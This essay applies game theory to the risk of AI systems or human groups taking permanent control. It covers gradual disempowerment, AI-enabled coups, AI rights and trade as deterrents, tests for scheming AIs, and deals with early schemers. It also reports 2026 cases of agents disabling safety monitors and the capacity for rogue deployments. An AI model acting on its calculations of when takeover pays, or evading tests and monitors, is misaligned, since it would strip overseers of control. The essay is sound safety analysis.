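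Bales considers it an open empirical question whether AIs will develop broad goals, and guesses that they will not seek power insatiably. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) gives more weight to the argument that an AI with the wrong goals would try to take over, but accepts that settling the question would require extensive empirical evidence. Saklakov's calculation can show what a patient maximiser would do, but not whether developers will build one.

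### Losing control without a decisive move

In Saklakov's model, people lose control at a particular moment. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a loss of control that has no such moment and does not require any AI to seek power. They argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to consider people's interests.

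People lose the power to punish by withholding their cooperation, as when they strike, refuse to pay taxes or disobey orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. They add that attempts to repair one institution may weaken another. For example, if AI took most jobs and the state supported everyone from taxes on AI profits, people would have an income, but the state would gain economic power over them.

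Humans can lose control to AI without any player deviating. For example, 100 firms might each gain 2 by handing their decisions to AI, while each firm that does so lowers the payoff of all 100 owners by 0.1 each, because they lose influence over the economy. A firm gains 1.9 by delegating whatever the others do, but if they all delegate, every owner ends up 8 worse off. This is a prisoner's dilemma with many players, and only their combined choices make the change permanent.

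Patient owners might still hold back, as patient fishermen do when overfishing would destroy a lake. But they would need to know roughly where the danger lies. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a "reversibility threshold" beyond which normal institutions can no longer rebuild lost human expertise, but leaves its location to future research. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, this kind of uncertainty made most groups fail.

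Powell's work on war suggests another reason people might not resist. A declining side fights when it is about to lose a lot of power at once, but makes concessions when each loss is small. People who lose a little influence every year may therefore never have enough reason to stop the process, although they would have fought the whole change if it had come in one step.

Small risks can also add up without any decline in influence. In *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026), the chance of an irreversible loss grows with the number of actions that AIs take. If each action independently had a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing such a loss, the chance of at least one loss over 100,000 actions would be about 63%.

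It is harder to establish whether a gradual process would end in an absorbing state. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents a formal model in which people lose their skills once AI passes a critical level of capability. They relearn at a rate proportional to their remaining skill, so a society that has lost nearly all its skill recovers extremely slowly. The paper recommends regular practice without AI, much as American aviation regulators encourage pilots to fly manually. The irreversibility follows from the assumed learning rule, however, and a society that kept good records and a few teachers might recover faster.

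*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* describes a threshold with a weaker kind of permanence. Beyond it, people could still rebuild their expertise, but institutions would find it cheaper to keep using AI. This is closer to grim trigger than to an absorbing state, because the players could return to the earlier situation if enough of them chose to. The difference may matter little if no player ever has a reason to move back first.

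Kulveit and colleagues call the loss "effectively irreversible" but do not claim that it is inevitable. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which criticises their scenario, notes that accounts of this kind all assume technological progress will continue uninterrupted. If progress stopped while firms and states still needed people, people would keep some of their power to withhold cooperation.

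Gradual disempowerment therefore fits a stochastic game with many states better than a game with one decisive move. Overseers who watch only for an attempted takeover would miss it. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the change, for example by tracking AI's share of major corporate decisions and how much money AIs spend without supervision.

### Rulers who no longer need other people

The player who makes the absorbing move may also be human. Bales mentions that a small group could use AI to seize power over everyone else. The AI would not need goals of its own for this to happen. Such a coup is easier to describe as a game than gradual disempowerment is, because it has a deviator and a decisive move.

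Coups have always been hard because they take many people. Kulveit and colleagues observe that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces, and that those people can refuse orders or let others overthrow the government. In the repeated game, each of them is a player who can punish a would-be dictator. AI-controlled weapons and surveillance could replace these people and so remove their power to refuse.

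Suppose a coup needs the cooperation of 20 officers, and each independently has a 10% chance of refusing. The coup succeeds only if nobody refuses, and the probability of that is about 12%. If AI can do the work of 15 of the officers, the probability rises to about 59%. In the earlier version of the grab with a larger prize, the payoffs per period are 3 for cooperation, 10 for success and 1 for failure. A very patient leader with these payoffs would attempt the coup if its chance of success were above 22%, so replacing the 15 officers with AI would make the coup worth attempting for that leader.

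AI could also make up for a lack of allies, just as extra power would let the strongest player in the coalition model remove the other two without help. After the coup, the people a leader once needed would lose their bargaining power, because the new ruler could govern without them.

Making an AI obedient does not prevent someone from using it to stage a coup. In Saklakov's model, people are safe if the AI itself has nothing to gain from taking over, but an AI that faithfully served the leader of a coup would meet that condition. Safety would then depend on whether the leader gains more from taking over than from holding back. Protection would have to come from limits on whose orders the AI follows, or from keeping enough people in positions where they can refuse to cooperate.

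Human rulers also grow old and die, which makes their power less permanent than that of an AI that can copy itself. But a ruler who replaced the army with AI would have few people left to keep the AI in check. If the AI then pursued goals of its own, a human coup could be the first step towards an AI takeover.

### What AI agents did in 2026

No public evidence from 2026 shows that an AI has put itself permanently beyond correction. It is more useful to ask whether AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, take smaller steps that make later correction harder. In Saklakov's model, such steps would be valuable to a patient AI. With a discount factor of δ = 0.99, cutting the risk of shutdown from 1% to 0.5% per period raises the value of compliance from about 50 to 67 periods' reward. The AI would therefore give up as much as 16 periods' reward for that reduction, even without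 a takeover.

The broadest assessment is the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates the risks of advanced AI. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored them. METR asked whether agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not the means to make it highly robust.

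A small rogue deployment is not an absorbing state if the company can find it and shut it down. In the model of a grab that may fail, the agents had a chance to act but a low chance of lasting success. METR expected that rogue deployments could become much more robust within months, so a finding from March 2026 may understate the risk at the end of the year. The companies could also withdraw without explanation before approving the release of their information. METR avoided some unflattering claims that it could not firmly support or that mattered little to its conclusions.

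OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described unwanted actions by a model trained for long tasks. The company's tests before deployment had missed these failures, and it discovered them only after people had begun to use the model. It then paused access, built new tests and monitoring, improved the model's training, and restored limited access. This is how correction works in an ordinary repeated game, where the overseer notices bad conduct, withdraws cooperation and resumes it on new terms. The model had not taken away OpenAI's ability to do this.

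*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that some of OpenAI's agents weakened safety monitoring during internal work. OpenAI, which disclosed this in October, had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring. The cause matters for the comparison with a game because an agent that misreads an instruction makes a mistake that better training might correct, while one that tries to avoid being watched behaves like a player that values freedom from punishment. In either case, people could be less able to notice the next problem.

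Newer models may behave better. OpenAI reported in September that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, its GPT-6 Astra model received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But if companies gave the newer model more than twice as much work, the total number of incidents could still rise. The simulation also measured behaviour only in ordinary work, and a player waiting for a good opportunity to deviate would behave well until it had one.

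## Whether trade, law and reputation would restrain an AI able to entrench itself

An AI with a good opportunity to seize control might still decline it if peace were worth enough. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes making peace more valuable by giving AIs some of the legal rights that companies already have. The proposal concerns AIs that are roughly as capable as people, can plan strategically, and are *misaligned*, meaning they pursue goals people do not share.

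### Why each side would attack

Under present law, an AI belongs to the company that made it. The company may delete or retrain the AI, and has good reason to if a replacement would serve the company better. Either would stop the AI from achieving its goals, so the AI has a reason to resist. Since the police and the government would take the company's side, the AI would have to disable people in general. Each side would also want its attack to do permanent damage, because an enemy that recovers can strike back.

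Salib and Goldstein represent this with the payoffs below. The first number in each cell goes to the AI.

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma with only one round, because an attack ends the game. Threatening the AI with legal penalties doesn't help, since it already expects deletion and has nothing more to lose. In an interview with Daniel Filan (2025) for the podcast AXRP, Salib agreed that the dilemma disappears if the AI is too weak to threaten anyone or so strong that it has little to fear from a war.

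A right not to be deleted could give an AI reason to obey, but only with some payoffs. In Salib and Goldstein's example, such a right gives an obedient AI 1,500 when people exploit it and leaves people with 3,500. The AI then prefers obeying to fighting, and people prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have to give up more than 1,000 to keep the AI obedient but less than 999 to gain anything by exploiting it, so no amount would work. People also lose something whenever they honour the right, so the AI would expect them to withdraw it eventually.

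A contract not to attack would be worthless, because a successful attacker would leave no court to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein rely on small, ordinary contracts, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in exchange for computing time. Without enforceable contracts, this trade is a small prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets 3 if both perform, but a side that cheats while the other performs gets 5. If a court makes the cheat pay compensation, cheating brings only 2, so both perform. The AI also needs the right to own property, or people could take what it earned. And it needs the right to sue anyone who damages it, or people could extort its earnings with threats.

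In the combined game, the two sides can trade every round for 3 each, or either can attack and end the game. Attacking a trading partner still yields 5,000. After 1,667 rounds of trade, each side has gained 5,001, so Salib and Goldstein conclude that peace is now worth more than attack.

### Which attacks trade can deter

The figure of 1,667 rounds is right only if an attacker would lose its past earnings. But an AI that has used its computing time to pursue its own goals has already benefited, so it would lose only future trade by attacking. The three-round example in the article's appendix has the same flaw. Trading in every round yields 12 in total, while attacking in the last round yields 10, even though the attacker has already earned 8. If it kept the 8, its total would be 18, and cooperation would unravel from the last round back to the first.

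Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and suggest that it would generally just increase the number of rounds required. But if the discount factor δ is too low, no number of rounds is enough. Permanent trade is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. This threshold is easier to meet if the two sides trade every day, when it corresponds to a yearly discount factor of about 0.80, than if they trade once a month, when it corresponds to about 0.993.

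A more serious problem is that the model gives the attacker a single payoff and nothing afterwards, whereas an AI that had seized the world's computers and factories could go on using them. In the notation of the permanent grab, R is 3, T is 5,000 and Salib and Goldstein set W at 0. If W were 2, the threshold for δ would rise to 0.9998. If W were 4, no amount of patience would preserve peace.

Trade raises R, but it does not by itself reduce W. Suppose a very patient AI would earn 10 per period after a successful seizure and nothing after a failed one. It holds back if its chance of success is at most R/10. Trade may also increase W by making people richer. The last column of the table assumes that W grows by half as much as the AI's income from trade.

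| AI's income per period in peace | Limit on the chance of success if W stays at 10 | Limit if W grows with trade |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (no trade) | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | 50% | 45% |
| 8 | 80% | 64% |
| 10 | 100% | 74% |

If trade raises the AI's income from 3 to 5 and W stays at 10, trade changes the AI's decision only when an attack has between a 30% and a 50% chance of success. Below that range the AI would hold back even without trade, and above it the AI would attack despite trade. To deter an AI that was certain to win, peace would have to be worth at least as much to it as owning everything.

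Rights could also deter an AI by making people less likely to shut it down. In Saklakov's model, avoiding shutdown is the only motive for takeover. Salib and Goldstein also suggest reducing W directly, for example with a "dead hand", an automatic system that would cripple the production of advanced chips after a takeover. If this cut W from 10 to 6, an AI earning 5 in peace would attempt a takeover only if its chance of success exceeded 83%. However, the system would have to survive the attack, and it could do great damage if it were triggered by mistake.

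Fear can cause a war even when trade is worth more than a successful attack, as in Chassang and Padro i Miquel's model of armed groups. This is because a player who expects an attack gets 1,000 by fighting and nothing by trading. If each side thinks the other is equally likely to trade or attack, it will trade only if permanent trade is worth more than 6,000, not just more than the 5,000 from a successful attack. Salib and Goldstein therefore recommend granting AIs rights early, while they are too weak to demand them. People could keep everything such AIs produce, so giving up a share would be a credible sign that people intend to cooperate.

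Among people, trade tends to go with peace. Salib and Goldstein cite a review in which about twice as many studies linked trade to peace as to conflict. They also cite a randomised trial in which Israelis who received a chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But these people and countries expected to go on living beside each other, so the studies provide little evidence about how a party that could put itself beyond retaliation would behave.

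Salib's example of Guatemala comes closer. The United States could seize the country's natural resources without serious military resistance, he told Filan, but it buys Guatemalan coffee instead. The example shows that a much stronger party may prefer trade, although the United States helped overthrow Guatemala's government in 1954. The United States also has to consider how other countries would react to a conquest, while an AI that had disempowered everyone would not.

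### AIs that keep growing stronger

Trade could enrich an AI until it no longer needs its partners. Filan pointed out that software is easier to improve than people, so both sides may foresee a time when AIs can take whatever they want. People would then have a reason to strike first, and AIs would have a reason to preempt them. Salib said one should be "medium worried" about this. He accepted that the two sides will fight now if both can predict when trade will stop being worthwhile and the date is near enough to matter.

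His main reply is that trade may stay worthwhile for much longer than people expect, because of *comparative advantage*. In the article's example, Alice is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. Betty would take an hour and charge $300. Alice gains $200 by hiring Betty and spending the half-hour on legal work worth $500. Similarly, an AI that is better than people at everything might pay them to look after its machines so it can use its computing power for something it values more.

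Whether trade with people would restrain the AI depends on what it is short of. If it lacks chips, people are useful, because they can work without using any. If it lacks energy, it may prefer to let people starve and use the energy they would have consumed. Filan added that wages could fall below what people need to live on, and that explaining a task to a person might take a far more intelligent AI more effort than the work was worth. Salib agreed that both were possible.

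Comparative advantage also shows only that Alice should hire Betty instead of doing the work herself. If Alice could take Betty's $50,000 in savings without ever facing consequences, the $200 a year she saves by hiring Betty to do her taxes would not stop her. To show that peace would last, Salib and Goldstein would need to show that an AI gains more from people's work than it would from taking their land, energy and machines.

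They sort AIs into three groups. Low-power AIs are easy to control, high-power AIs can defeat people while losing almost nothing, and moderate-power AIs are dangerous but still have something to lose. They think rights make a difference only for moderate-power AIs. Without rights, these AIs would attack at once, so the worst outcome of granting rights is that the war comes later, when the AI is strong enough to win easily.

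This argument assumes that an AI without rights is certain to attack. Suppose instead that it earns 3 in peace, could seize 10, and has a 20% chance of success. It holds back, because attacking is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 30%. Now suppose that rights allow it to trade, which raises its income to 5, but that it uses its earnings to raise its chance of success to 60%. Attacking is now worthwhile above 50%, so granting the rights causes a war.

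Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights. The duties would forbid AIs to improve themselves without human oversight, for example, or to spend money on weapons or political influence. Once an AI has property and contracts, a court can punish it by taking some of them away. Salib also suggested making rights conditional on accepting rules that slow AI progress. Such rules might prevent the large, sudden shifts in power that lead to war in Powell's model. But they would bind AIs only while people, or other AIs, could enforce them.

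### Reputation and promises when punishment is no longer possible

Filan suggested that reputation might serve much of the purpose of contracts. He was unlikely to go to court over a phone stolen abroad, because the case would cost more than the phone. But he could trust an airline, since he could tell everyone if it took his money and didn't provide the flight. Salib replied that reputation works best when the law already protects both parties. If an AI's owner can lawfully empty its account, a good reputation is of little use to the AI. Reputation can replace law in small communities whose members deal with each other repeatedly, but it is less reliable between strangers.

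Reputation also restrains an AI only if someone can later withhold something it wants. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this objection in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine a young AI that could still be shut down. It offers to share the universe with people if they let it grow into a *superintelligence*, an AI far more capable than any person. Once it has grown, people can no longer punish it, so it has no practical reason to give them anything.

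Yudkowsky and Soares compare the situation of an AI able to entrench itself to the last round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. European powers broke treaties with Native American tribes when the tribes could no longer resist, despite any harm to their own reputation.

People sometimes keep promises when they have nothing to gain. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is because evolution could more easily produce a general dislike of cheating than one that applies only when reputation is at stake. They doubt that AI training would produce the same general dislike. This prediction is less certain than the point about punishment. Developers can deliberately train an AI to keep its word, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept that weaker AIs may do so. They expect the habit to fail as the AI becomes superintelligent, and they compare its early promises to promises adults made at age four.

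Even if an AI could bind itself, people would have no way to check that it had done so. Yudkowsky and Soares compare them to someone buying a used car for $8,000 that is worth $10,000 if it works and nothing if it doesn't. The buyer should pay only if the chance that the car works is above 80%. The seller's promise that it works doesn't help, because a dishonest seller would make the same promise as an honest one.

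Two superintelligences might solve this problem by examining each other. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a program called FairBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Any two FairBots cooperate, even in a prisoner's dilemma they play only once. People cannot yet examine an AI well enough to prove that it will cooperate, let alone predict how a more intelligent version of it would decide.

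Salib and Goldstein would accept much of this, since they also think that rights are useless against a high-power AI. They disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares mainly about how long AIs will stay below that level and whether people can use that time to make peace last.

### Law among many AIs

Other AIs may still be able to punish an AI that people cannot. The economist Robin Hanson argued along these lines in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009). He suggested that someone choosing a country to retire to would care less about the inhabitants' values than about whether they respected property. If future robots far surpass people, people will be like retirees, with savings but few useful skills. People could live well as long as the robots kept the peace with them under the same law that the robots used among themselves.

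Matthew Barnett, a former Epoch AI researcher, also expects AIs to rely on shared law and to prefer compromise to a destructive war. According to Filan, Barnett thinks human wages could well fall below subsistence. If both views are right, people will need to live on what they own, and their safety will depend more on property law than on selling their labour.

AIs might leave people's property alone if seizing it made them fear for their own. Suppose ten equally powerful AIs own 95% of the world's wealth and people own 5%. If the AIs seized and divided the people's share, each would go from 9.5% to 10%. But each might then fear that the others would one day do the same to it. If the seizure raised that risk by more than five percentage points, each AI would do better to leave people alone. Fear of being next also restrained the players in Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's model. People might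 be safer if they owned less. If they owned half of everything, the AIs would double their wealth by taking it, and the risk would have to rise by more than 50 points to deter them.

The argument fails if AIs can rob people without putting their own property at risk. European settlers upheld property law among themselves while they took land from Native Americans. AIs might similarly respect one another's property but not people's, especially if they could check one another's intentions in ways that people could not.

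One reader of Hanson's post asked why developers who could make robots value obedience to the law would not also give them other good values. Hanson's argument is most useful if developers cannot reliably instill values, but then the robots need another reason to obey. A second reader replied that the law would have to stop any one AI from gaining central power. Shared law is a weak protection against an AI that can defeat all the others, because that AI no longer needs the law's protection.

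### What a clean record shows

People might try to avoid these problems by trusting only AIs that have behaved well for a long time. Suppose an AI is equally likely to be faithful, meaning that it would never seize control, or opportunistic, meaning that it will behave well until it has a decisive opportunity. Bayes' rule says how to update these odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the record if faithful ÷ chance of the record if opportunistic).

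Before the opportunity arises, both kinds of AI are certain to produce a clean record, so the fraction is 1 and the odds are still even after 1,000 clean tasks, or a million. The record may show that the AI is competent and makes few mistakes, but not what it would do with decisive power.

A clean record is stronger evidence if opportunistic AIs sometimes slip. An opportunistic AI that misbehaves in one task in 1,000 has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 tasks without a slip, so a clean record of that length would lower a 50% probability that an AI is opportunistic to 27%. But a more capable AI would probably slip less often, so its clean record would be weaker evidence in the cases where people most needed it.

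A better test would make the AI believe that it had a decisive opportunity when it did not. Suppose an opportunistic AI recognises nine in ten such tests and tries to seize the opportunity in the rest. If an AI passes 20 independent tests, the probability that it is opportunistic falls from 50% to about 11%. Independence matters because, if the AI recognises every test of a certain kind, running more of them provides no further evidence.

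Researchers could also look for evidence inside the AI. Suppose a detector flags 80% of opportunistic AIs and 5% of faithful ones. If the probability that an AI is opportunistic starts at 50%, a flag would raise it to 94%, and the absence of one would lower it to 17%. To measure the detector's error rates, researchers would need AIs whose intentions they already knew, and those AIs might not resemble the one in question.

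Restraint is better evidence that an AI is faithful when the AI won't have a better chance to entrench itself later, for example because it expects a newer model to replace it next month. Even this evidence may not apply to its successor, or to the same AI after further training.

### Deals with early AI systems

An AI that expects a more capable one to replace it soon might prefer a modest payment to a small chance of power. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, a 2025 paper by Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris, proposes offering such an AI a deal. *Schemers* here are misaligned AIs that hide their aims and act strategically. The AI would reveal its misalignment, stop sabotaging safety research and report security flaws. In return, the developer would donate money to a foundation that would spend it as the AI wished, as long as this did no harm. Most of the money would stay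 in escrow until people could judge whether the AI had kept its side.

The proposal is mainly for AIs with no more than a 1% chance of gaining substantial control of the future. Suppose such an AI wants as much control as possible, values each additional share equally, and thinks people are 50% likely to deliver what they offer. To give up a 1% chance of controlling everything, it would need an offer of more than 2% of everything. With a 40% chance, it would need more than 80%, and with a chance above 50%, no offer would be enough.

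An AI with limited wants takes much less to satisfy. If a modest payment would give it everything it cared about, it would accept even if it had a 40% chance of seizing control, because the deal would be more likely to give it what it wanted. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the proposal calls the case for offering deals extremely strong because schemers of this kind may exist.

The table compares the promises in such a deal by what the other side could do later.

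| Promise | What the other side could do later |
|---|---|
| The AI reveals a security flaw | People can check it immediately, so nothing is left to enforce |
| The AI stops sabotaging research | People can check its work with better tools and withhold the money |
| The AI will share power once it is dominant | People can do nothing |
| People give the AI computing time now | The AI has already used it, so nothing is left to enforce |
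| People will pay the AI after they have checked its work | The AI may no longer be running, but the foundation's trustees could act for it |

Promises that people can check while they are still in control are therefore the most useful. Yudkowsky and Soares reject deals in which people let an AI become dominant in exchange for a share of the future. The escrow arrangement avoids their objection because the AI receives the money only if people remain in control. It also gives an early AI a reason to help people against later ones.

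Later AIs might offer an early scheming AI more for its help than people would, but they can't make an agreement with it because they don't exist yet. Once a later AI had won, it would have no more practical reason to reward its helper than to reward people. Redwood Research therefore considers people the more promising partner in most cases.

People's promises are the weaker ones in these deals. An AI cannot sue, and by default it will not remember the negotiation, while the developer will remember whatever the AI revealed. The developer could use a confession to retrain the AI and then refuse to pay. The problem of the clean record also applies to developers, because a company that has kept small promises may still break a large one. Redwood Research suggests paying at once whenever people can verify the AI's help immediately, and choosing trustees who care about the foundation's purpose.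 Another 2025 proposal, by Lukas Finnveden, is that developers should commit to honesty in certain conversations with AIs, so that an AI can tell a real offer from a test.

People could also make their own absorbing move less final by storing a copy of an AI instead of deleting it. Whether this makes peace safer depends on which AIs they store. The AI that earns 3 in peace, 10 if it seizes control and nothing if it tries and fails will hold back as long as its chance of success is no more than 30%. If people store only AIs that have behaved well, and this raises the value of peace to 4, the limit rises to 40%. If they also store AIs that have attacked them, and this raises the value of failure to 2, the limit falls to 25%, which is worse than storing none.

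Repeating deals with the same AI would let both sides start small, but according to *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, many of the obstacles to one-off deals would probably remain. Waiting can also destroy a deal, because some agreements benefit both sides only while neither knows how things will turn out (Forethought, *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?*, 2026). Suppose people and an AI each have an even chance of ending up with everything, and each considers half of everything 80% as good as the whole. An equal split is then worth 0.8 to each of them, compared with 0.5 from the gamble. Once they know who will win, the winner would lose 0.2 by sharing. They would therefore have to agree before they know, and the agreement would hold only if the loser, or someone else, could still enforce it afterwards.
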